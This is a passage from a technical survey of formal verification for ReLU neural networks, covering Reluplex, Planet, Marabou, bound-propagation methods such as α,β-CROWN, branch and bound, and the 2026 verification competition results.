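Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their network adds up |xᵢ − ½| over all m inputs. For each clause, it then subtracts a ReLU that is positive when the clause fails. The query requires the output to be m/2. The first sum reaches m/2 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1, and any failed clause pulls the output below m/2. The problem also remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

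Unless P = NP, these results rule out a method that is fast on every network and query, but they provide little information about any particular trained network. The hard networks encode logic puzzles, with a separate input for each variable. In a network with five inputs and a single hidden layer, the number of regions grows only with the fifth power of the width, so the one-layer result does not apply. The theorem also concerns exact answers, so it does not apply to methods that may return "unknown".

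### What Reluplex could do in 2017

Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers had handled networks with about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. For each of eight test properties, a solver had four hours to determine whether one chosen output could reach a certain value. In every case it could. The times are in seconds, and a dash means no answer within the limit.

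| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The first four are SMT solvers, which had no built-in support for ReLUs and computed with exact fractions. Gurobi is a commercial solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. It was fast when it could answer without splitting into cases, but otherwise ran out of time.

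The comparison is less damning for Gurobi than it looks, because the encoding probably held it back. The usual way to express a ReLU for such a solver is to add a variable d that is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", together with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Md, h ≤ z + M(1 − d),

where M is a constant at least as large as any value z can take, positive or negative. Katz and colleagues used a similar encoding with "a very large positive constant". The solver begins by letting d take fractional values, and the resulting bound depends heavily on M. For the two-input example, M = 1000 gives an upper bound of 1001 on y, while M = 2, the smallest valid choice, gives 3.

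The main experiment tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks in 171 queries. Reluplex proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The times below are totals for all the networks in each row.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 41 | proved | 110 h | 1,522,384 |
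| | 4 | timeout | | |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | proved | 8 min | 88,388 |
| | 35 | violated | 23 h | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder ahead, approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 7.8 h | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 3.5 h | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 h | 58,914 |
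| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 h | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 h | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 h | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 h | 88,520 |

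Reluplex avoided most of the search. Property 3 took about 1,200 splits per network, against 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. The deepest chain of nested splits, for property 8, had 69 levels, so every path left at least 231 of the 300 neurons unsplit.

Reluplex's performance depends heavily on the size of the input box. The average query for property 3, whose box is tiny, took 11 minutes. Property 7 covers the network's entire input range, and Reluplex could not decide it. A larger box gives looser bounds, so Reluplex can settle fewer neurons in advance. This limits what the experiment establishes, because the most informative queries about a network were also the hardest to answer.

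The 35 counterexamples to property 2 came from the faulty specification described earlier. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault in the network, which disagreed on that input with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues reported that retraining would address it.

They also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary points and five distances δ. In the table, "robust" means Reluplex proved that the advisory stays the same within δ, "not" means it found an input within δ where the advisory changes, and times are in seconds.

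| Point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not, 135 | not, 239 | not, 24 | robust, 609 | robust, 57 |
| 2 | robust, 5,880 | robust, 1,167 | robust, 285 | robust, 57 | robust, 5 |
| 3 | robust, 863 | robust, 436 | robust, 99 | robust, 53 | robust, 1 |
| 4 | not, 2 | not, 977 | not, 1,168 | robust, 656 | robust, 7 |
| 5 | robust, 14,560 | robust, 4,344 | robust, 1,331 | robust, 221 | robust, 6 |

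Proofs become slower as δ grows, for the same reason as with property 7. At point 5, the time rose from 6 seconds to 4 hours. At point 4, finding a counterexample took 2 seconds at δ = 0.1 but almost 20 minutes at 0.05, presumably because few inputs that close to the point change the advisory. Repeating the query with intermediate distances narrows the range for the largest safe δ, which for points 1 and 4 lies between 0.025 and 0.05. For global robustness, which needs two copies of the network, Reluplex succeeded only on small networks.

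### A linear approximation to guide the search

In the same year, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, attacked the problem from the other side. Reluplex at first ignores the link between z and h. Ehlers's tool, Planet, gives the solver an approximate version of it from the start. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the tool requires

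h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle that contains every input-output pair the neuron can produce. The constraints therefore over-approximate the whole network, and one linear program can rule out many patterns at once.

For the two-input example, l = −2 and u = 2, so h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, adding these inequalities gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so y is at most 3, a tighter bound than the 4 from plain intervals.

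Ehlers also adds the query to the constraints and recomputes the smallest and largest value of every variable. For the query y ≥ 2.5, the inequality y ≤ x1 + 2 implies x1 ≥ 0.5. Then z1 and z2 are at least −0.5, the triangles shrink, and the new ones give y ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. That contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the query is UNSAT without any splits. Queries with thresholds closer to the true maximum of 2 need more rounds of tightening, and y ≥ 2.1 needs four.

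When tightening is not enough, Planet uses a SAT solver to choose whether neurons are on or off, one at a time. After each choice, Planet passes the new bounds through the network to see whether they settle other neurons, which takes much less computation than solving a linear program. Before the next choice, it solves a linear program to check whether the choices so far are compatible with the approximation. If they are not, Planet looks for a small subset of them that is contradictory. It allows each choice to be violated for a penalty, minimises the total penalty, makes the worst-violated choice strict, and repeats until the strict choices alone have no solution. The SAT solver then records this combination as impossible and avoids it for the rest of the search. Reluplex's conflict analysis could skip back over irrelevant splits, but Planet's records also rule out combinations that the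 search has not reached yet.

Planet also supports max-pooling layers, which are common in image networks and in which each neuron outputs the largest of several inputs. Its first test was a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Ehlers ran 500 robustness queries with a limit of one hour each. Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical on the plain encoding. Adding Planet's linear approximation made both much faster, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. This supports the suspicion that the encoding caused much of Gurobi's poor performance in the ACAS Xu comparison, although that comparison used different networks.

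The second test used a network for handwritten digits with 1,341 nodes and about 95% accuracy. Ehlers asked for an image that the network classifies as a 2 with a score at least δ above every other digit's. Planet found one for δ = 20 in under five minutes and for δ = 30 in 33 minutes. For δ = 35 it had no answer after four hours, and for δ = 50 it proved in under five minutes that no such image exists. It also proved in under two minutes that changing the inner pixels of a certain 3 by up to 8% could not make the network classify it as a 4, but at 12% it again ran out of time. As with point 4 in the ACAS Xu experiment, the hard queries are the ones near the boundary between true and false, and these are the queries needed to determine a network's safety margin.

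### Marabou

Marabou, the direct successor of Reluplex, began as a complete rewrite and has since incorporated ideas from the rest of the field. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that no longer uses the original Reluplex procedure by default. It still searches through cases by splitting on neurons, but within each case it runs a procedure called DeepSoI, where "SoI" stands for "sum of infeasibilities".

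DeepSoI replaces the one-at-a-time repairs with a search that tries to reduce the total ReLU violation over all neurons to zero. For a ReLU whose variables already satisfy h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, the violation can be measured as the smaller of h and h − z, which is zero exactly when h = max(0, z). The search is partly random to avoid getting stuck. If the total reaches zero, the assignment is a real solution. If Marabou has to split, it picks the neuron it estimates has the largest effect on the total, whereas Reluplex split on the neuron it had repaired most often.

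Marabou also computes new bounds for the whole network, layer by layer, every time it enters a new case. For networks with at most ten inputs, it can divide the input box into parts and solve them in parallel. It now expresses a split only as a change of bounds, so it never has to add equations to the tableau or save a copy to return to. Wu and colleagues found that this change cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

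In a test on 745 queries from four applications, with one processor core and a one-hour limit per query, the new version of Marabou was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou came second overall and first among tools that run on ordinary processors.

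Marabou now also handles more than ten kinds of non-linear function besides the ReLU, although its exact search still covers only piecewise linear ones. Other researchers have used it to look for endless loops in a robot's navigation. They chained k copies of the control network together with the equations of motion and checked whether the robot could return to its starting state. Marabou found loops that gradient-based search had missed, and some of them also occurred on the real robot. Another team checked whether users of a job scheduler could get their jobs run earlier by lying about the resources they needed. Marabou proved this impossible for most of the job profiles they examined, but it also found cases where lying worked.

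Researchers are still improving the part of the solver that determines how many cases the search must visit. In 2024, Wu and colleagues were adding the full form of conflict learning that SAT solvers use. Two papers from July 2026 extend Marabou with lookahead, another idea from SAT solving, in which the solver tries possible splits before choosing one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* uses these trials to choose the next neuron to split on, and compares the results with two of Marabou's existing rules on digit-recognition networks of up to six layers of 256 neurons. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* keeps facts learned during the trials, and includes the ACAS Xu networks among its tests. Both papers also add their methods to α-β-CROWN, a verifier that relies on computing bounds quickly on graphics processors, as today's fastest tools do.

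### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the image, followed by pooling layers and then fully connected layers. Reluplex accepted only fully connected layers, so Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-Reluplex*, run it on that part of the network alone. They pass an image through the earlier layers to get a list of features, then use Reluplex to check whether changing each feature by at most δ can change the class. If Reluplex finds such a change, they work backwards to an image by reversing the pooling step and solving a linear program for each convolutional layer. When a linear program has no solution, no image fits the reconstructed features, and they discard the counterexample as spurious.

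For one handwritten 6, Reluplex proved robustness at δ = 0.2. At 0.3 it found features that the network classifies as a 5, and at 0.5 it also found some that the network classifies as an 8. Retraining on 300 of the reconstructed images raised accuracy on such images from 0% to 99.65% and lowered accuracy on normal ones by only 0.09 percentage points.

The proof at δ = 0.2 is weaker than a robustness proof for the whole network, because δ measures distance between features, not between images. Two images that look almost the same may have features more than 0.2 apart, and the proof does not cover them. The reconstruction is also inexact, because the reverse pooling step lowers values that are too high but never raises any. If a pooling window contains 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the counterexample needs a maximum of 7, the maximum stays at 6. Each reconstructed image therefore has to go through the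 network again to confirm that it is misclassified.

Exact methods can skip this detour. As Ehlers pointed out, a convolutional layer is a set of linear neurons that share weights, so a solver can encode it like any other layer. Planet verified its digit network, including convolution and pooling, against changes to the pixels themselves. This makes the search larger, because it has to include every pixel and every pooling neuron. Xu and colleagues avoid most of that increase but still describe their method as limited to fairly small networks. Their digit classifier has a little over 4,000 ReLUs, and they consider networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of colour photographs, out of reach.

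## Bounding the output and splitting into cases

Reluplex and its successors search for an input that violates the property. Today's leading verifiers mostly work by computing an upper bound on the output, and they split the query into cases only where that bound is too loose. To compute the bound, they pass the whole input set through the network at once. After each layer, they replace the set of values the neurons can take with a simpler set that contains it. The final set over-approximates the network's outputs, so an upper bound on it also holds for the network.

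The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program approximation that Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. Urban and Miné describe its use in aviation, where the Astrée analyser checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms. A feed-forward network has no loops or pointers to complicate the analysis, but every ReLU can add some imprecision, and later layers can magnify it.

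### Intervals, zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds

The output of a linear layer is easy to bound. The difficulty comes from the bend in the ReLU, which matters only when a neuron is unstable, that is, when its sum z has a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. Every other neuron is stable, meaning it is always on or always off. In the example network, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2 over the box [−1,1]², so both neurons are unstable.

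Interval arithmetic stores only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. It bounds each weighted sum with the same rule that Reluplex uses to tighten bounds, and the ReLU then replaces negative limits with zero. This takes about as much work as running the network twice. In the example, interval arithmetic gives the earlier range of 0 to 4 for y. This range is too wide because z1 and z2 can't both be 2 for the same input, as z1 reaches 2 only at x2 = 1 and z2 only at x2 = −1.

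A zonotope keeps track of the inputs that neurons share. It expresses every value as a centre plus multiples of shared terms e1, e2 and so on, each of which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. With x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, the sums z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2 are exact. For an unstable neuron, the usual method encloses the bent line in a parallelogram whose sides have slope u/(u − l). Here that means z/2 ≤ h ≤ z/2 + 1, which a zonotope represents with one new term per neuron:

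h1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + e3/2, h2 = z2/2 + 1/2 + e4/2.

In the sum, e2 cancels, leaving y = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit improves from 4 to 3, but the lower limit is worse than with intervals because the parallelogram allows negative values of h. The number of terms grows with the number of unstable neurons, but the calculation is all matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors handle efficiently.

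A star set is also a centre plus multiples of fixed directions, but the multipliers can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities. It can therefore represent the triangle from Ehlers's tool exactly. This gives the same upper limit, y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3, and the lower limit returns to 0. But finding a limit for any neuron now requires solving a linear program. A star-set tool can also cut the set at z = 0 and continue with both halves, which is exact. In the example, this produces four stars, one for each row of the exact table.

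Linear bounds, as in the CROWN method, avoid the solver by using two lines per unstable neuron. The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line is h ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The method combines these lines into a linear formula in the inputs, whose largest or smallest value over a box is easy to compute. The upper limit is again x1 + 2, which is at most 3, and the lower limit depends on the slopes.

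| Enclosure | Limits on y | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | two numbers per neuron |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | one extra term per unstable neuron |
| Star set with triangles | 0 to 3 | linear programs |
| Linear bounds, slopes of 1 | −2 to 3 | one backward pass per neuron |
| Linear bounds, slopes of 0 | 0 to 3 | the same, plus choosing the slopes |
| Exact range | 0 to 2 | up to one case per activation pattern |

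### Branch and bound

None of these enclosures proves that y never exceeds 2.5, because all of them allow at least 3. Branch and bound gets the missing precision by splitting. It computes a limit for the whole query, and if the limit is too high, it picks an unstable neuron and considers "on" and "off" separately. It closes every case whose limit is low enough and splits the others again. With linear bounds, the example takes two splits:

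| Case | Upper bound on y | Its largest value in the box | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 | split h1 |
| h1 off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | closed |
| h1 on | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 | split h2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 | 2 | closed |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2x1 | 2 | closed |

The three closed cases cover the whole box, and y is at most 2 in each, so y never exceeds 2.5. Reluplex would visit the same three cases, but here a formula closes each one, so no solver has to run.

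To show that a claim is false, the verifier must find an input that violates it, and it can use the bounds to choose where to look. For the claim that y never exceeds 1.8, the formula x1 + 2 is largest at x1 = 1, and running the network on (1, 0) gives 2, which refutes the claim. Most tools also begin with an attack such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input a small step towards a violation.

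Branch and bound, like Reluplex, is complete for ReLU networks because there are finitely many neurons to split, and once all of them are settled, a linear program gives the exact maximum. Good bounds close most branches long before every neuron is settled.

A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. In the example, it can halve the box at x1 = 0. The left half has a limit of 4/3. The right half has a limit of 8/3, so it needs another cut at x2 = 0, which gives two quarters with a limit of 2.5 each and again makes three cases in total. But input splitting can never prove that y is at most 2, which is also true. A small square of side s in the corner at (1, 1) contains the line where h2 switches, so its limit is 2 + s/2, which is above 2 however small s is. Splitting neurons proves the bound of 2 with the three cases in the table.

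The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks, much better than image classifiers with thousands. The zonotope-based tool PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### How α,β-CROWN computes its bounds

α,β-CROWN, a verifier from several American universities, is built on linear bounds. It expresses a property as f(x) > 0 and looks for a lower limit on f. For the claim about 2.5, f = 2.5 − h1 − h2. The calculation runs backwards through the network:

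1. Write f as a linear formula in the last hidden layer's outputs h.
2. Replace each unstable h with a line in z. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line αz; if negative, use the upper line. The new formula never exceeds f.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain, and set each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula smallest.

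In the example, both coefficients are −1, so both neurons get the upper line. This gives f ≥ 0.5 − x1. The right-hand side can be as low as −0.5, which is the same information as y ≤ 3. The lines depend on the limits l and u of every hidden neuron, so the tool first finds each neuron's limits by running the procedure with that neuron in place of the output.

The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. In the example, the lower limit on y is the smallest value of α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2) over the box, which is −2 times the larger slope. Slopes of 1 give −2, slopes of ½ give −1, as with the zonotope, and slopes of 0 give 0, the exact answer. In a deep network, the best slope differs from neuron to neuron. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. Every slope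 between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop adjusting at any time without losing soundness.

If the limits on the hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over the triangles. But the slopes in earlier layers also affect those limits, so gradient ascent can improve the slopes and limits together, whereas a linear program uses fixed limits. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, the optimised bounds became tighter than those of a linear program built from the initial limits.

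#### Split constraints as multipliers

Splitting creates a problem that changing the slopes cannot solve. When both neurons are on, y = 2x1. The minimum of this formula over the whole box is −2, but x1 is never negative when both neurons are on. The backward pass replaces the two ReLUs correctly but loses the conditions x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete, meaning that it can split every neuron and still not reach an answer. Their tool therefore switched to linear programs when the search got stuck or had accumulated 12,000 open cases.

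The β in the name stands for the remedy of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*. If a case requires z ≥ 0, then subtracting βz from the formula, for any β ≥ 0, can only lower its value on the inputs that belong to the case. The new formula is still a valid lower bound there, and it may have a higher minimum over the box. For a neuron that is off, the term is added instead. With both neurons on, the bound becomes

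y ≥ 2x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 1, everything cancels except y ≥ 0, which is the correct limit. Gradient ascent finds the multipliers along with the slopes, and any permitted multipliers also give a sound bound. Wang and colleagues proved that the best values give the same bound as the linear program with all its split constraints.

We can also use the multipliers to detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose x1 can only lie between −1 and −0.5. Each neuron can be on for some inputs, but the two are never on together. Setting β1 = β2 = β turns the bound into (2 − 2β)x1. For β above 1, its smallest value is β − 1, which grows without limit as β increases. This is possible only if the case is empty. With this check, branch and bound is complete without a separate solver.

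Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 300 robustness queries for three networks that classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Every method in this table uses the same rule for choosing neurons and a limit of one hour per query:

| Network | Linear programs | Optimised slopes, occasional linear programs | Slopes and multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 s, 36% timeouts | 695 s, 17% | 226 s, 6% |
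| Wide | 2,871 s, 49% | 496 s, 9% | 118 s, 3% |
| Deep | 2,751 s, 39% | 106 s, 1% | 6 s, 0% |

The other methods' figures come from their own developers, so differences in hardware probably account for part of the gap. The main reason for the gap is that the method with multipliers examines cases much faster, because a graphics processor can bound many of them simultaneously. On the Base network, it examined 510,000 cases per query, at under half a millisecond each, while the method with linear programs examined about 1,000, at over two seconds each. A better rule for choosing which neuron to split cut the average time on the Base network from 226 to 118 seconds. The rule uses a quick estimate to shortlist a few neurons, computes the bounds that splitting each would give, and picks the best.

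Splitting also compared well with more precise enclosures. For a digit classifier hardened against attacks, linear bounds without splitting proved robustness for 1% of the test images, taking a tenth of a second per image. Semidefinite programming, a more precise relaxation, proved it for 43.4% but took over 20 hours per image. Branch and bound with multipliers proved it for 70.5% in 21 seconds per image, close to the upper limit of 76.5% that attacks had established.

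#### Cutting planes

Triangles treat each neuron separately, so even perfect slopes leave a gap. A cutting plane is an additional inequality that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation do not. In the example, y = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|), so h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 holds throughout the box. The relaxation also allows h1 = h2 = 1.5 at the input (1, 0), which breaks this inequality. Adding the inequality gives y ≤ 2 without any splits. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) extends the backward pass to such inequalities, which enter the formula with multipliers in much the same way as split constraints. Finding useful cutting planes is hard, and this example relied on already knowing the exact function.

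The current tool can also pass queries on smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, along with its own tight limits on the neurons, which avoids the large constants that hampered Gurobi in the Reluplex comparison. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' description of another addition, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that the bounds have already settled and tightens the limits for the rest. The developers report that it more than halved the time needed to verify the stability of a control system.

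### NeuralSAT and clause learning

Ordinary branch and bound treats each case separately. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, also uses conflicts found in one case to rule out others. Like Ehlers's Planet, it sets neurons on or off the way a SAT solver sets variables, and it records a clause ruling out each combination that produces a conflict. Planet relied on linear programs to find conflicts, while NeuralSAT can detect many of them with faster bounds. For the claim that y ≤ 2.5, closing the case "h1 off" yields the clause "neuron 1 is on", since any counterexample must have neuron 1 on.

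Clause learning and branch and bound have also moved closer together. A clause that rules out two neurons both being on is equivalent to the inequality d1 + d2 ≤ 1, where d is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". α,β-CROWN now includes BICCOS, which derives cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search. NeuralSAT's developers emphasise that it runs on all kinds of benchmarks without tuning. It came second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026, but the rankings compare whole programs, so they don't isolate the effect of clause learning.

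### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 queries from the 24 regular benchmarks. Each team chose one of three types of cloud computer with the same rental cost, two with a graphics processor and one with a larger number of conventional processors. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scored nothing. There was no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescaled each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

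| Tool | Main method | Score | ACAS Xu queries solved, of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | 2344.0 | 186 |
| vibecheck | several enclosures combined | 2278.6 | 186 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 1813.6 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | bounds and clause learning | 1725.5 | 183 |
| NNV | star sets | 1149.5 | 177 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 1055.5 | 184 |
| Bright | linear bounds | 1000.5 | 179 |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes and intervals | 984.5 | 118 |
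| SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 92 |
| ACT | bounds with splitting | 650.3 | 178 |
| nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 183 |
| SobolBox | sampling, no proofs | 450.8 | 157 |
| Agate | intervals with input splitting | 0 | 85 |

The total scores depend as much on how many benchmarks a tool entered as on how well it performed. Bright entered only 11 benchmarks and averaged 91 points on them, but received nothing for the other 13. A benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. Several tools, including NeuralSAT, lost many points for incorrect answers, and a late bug in Agate's counterexamples reduced its score to zero. The developers could tune their tools for each benchmark, so a user with a new network may not get the same performance.

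Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines linear bounds with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. They describe only the solver as possibly new. Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the regular queries, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and gave no incorrect answers. More than half of the 65-point gap came from one benchmark on traffic signs, whose networks use a step function instead of the ReLU. Building a competitive verifier from published methods evidently no longer takes years of programming. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, a much older tool that finished eleventh, although it entered about half as many benchmarks and did not use a graphics processor.

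SuperSimple, which its developer entered as a baseline, shows that the difficulty lies mainly in finding proofs. It runs an attack, tries linear bounds once without splitting, and stops if neither settles the query. The attack found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but the bounds gave only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Some benchmarks had already excluded queries that simple bounds could prove, so the comparison understates how well such bounds work in general.

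### ACAS Xu nine years after Reluplex

The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark tests the first four of the original ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, giving 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The solved queries include property 7, which Reluplex could not decide.

Reluplex took 110 hours to prove property 1 for 41 networks and ran out of time on four others. The first 45 queries in the 2026 results appear to check the same property. PyRAT proved each of them in under three seconds, and vibecheck in under six. Newer hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but nnenum solved 183 of the 186 queries without a graphics processor.

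Splitting the inputs can more than make up for cruder bounds. SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties using linear bounds without splitting. Agate split the inputs and proved 85, even though its bounds are much cruder.

α,β-CROWN also answered all 50 queries about isomorphic ACAS Xu networks, with 46 proofs and four counterexamples. Four tools answered all 50 monotonicity queries, but every one of those had a counterexample, so that benchmark tested the search for violations and not the ability to prove anything.

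### Timeouts on robust image classifiers

Proofs are still much harder to get for image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a method designed to make robustness provable, then used α,β-CROWN to check 10,000 test images on each. For each image, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to determine whether any change to the pixels up to a given size could alter the classification. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. TinyImageNet, in the table below, is a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

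| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

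A timeout rate of 5% is enough to obscure the comparisons that such studies are meant to make. In the first pair, more images were proved robust for the standard network than for the wide one. But if all the timed-out images were robust, the standard network's share of robust images would be 72.62% and the wide network's would be 74.61%. The possible ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so the proofs do not establish which network in any pair is more robust on these images.

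Kaulen turned 60 of these queries into a competition benchmark, deliberately including many hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

### Why size alone does not predict difficulty

The number of parameters (weights and biases) is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. The following benchmarks are in order of their smallest network:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
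|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 152 | 150 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
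| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 110 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

The largest network, VGGNet-16, has 500,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet PyRAT solved most of its queries and only a tenth of those for the drone controller. Time limits explain part of this, since they averaged 20 minutes for VGGNet-16 and about half a minute for the controller. The choice of queries also matters, because some VGGNet-16 queries change only one pixel, while the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out queries that basic linear bounds could prove.

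The number of unstable neurons matters more than the number of parameters, because a stable neuron needs neither an approximation nor a split. The number of unstable neurons depends on the input set as well as the network. In the example, if the input set is a square that extends δ in each direction around (0.5, 0.25), both neurons stay on and the linear bounds are exact as long as δ is at most 0.125. At δ = 0.2 the second neuron is unstable, and over the full box both are.

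Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. The ReLUSplitter tool, from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while every output stays the same. One way to do this is to replace a neuron that is always on, and therefore outputs z, with

c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z),

where c lies inside the range of z. This always equals z, but it contains two unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck still solved all 120 queries in a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

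The distance between the true answer and the threshold also matters, as it did in the experiments with Reluplex and Planet. Networks built to be hard in theory may still be manageable in practice. One benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. Four tools solved all 100 of its queries.

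## Replacing the network with a smaller one

Bounding tools simplify the set of values at each layer but leave the network as it is. The alternative is to build a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's, and verify that one. If the smaller network's output never exceeds a limit, neither does the original's.

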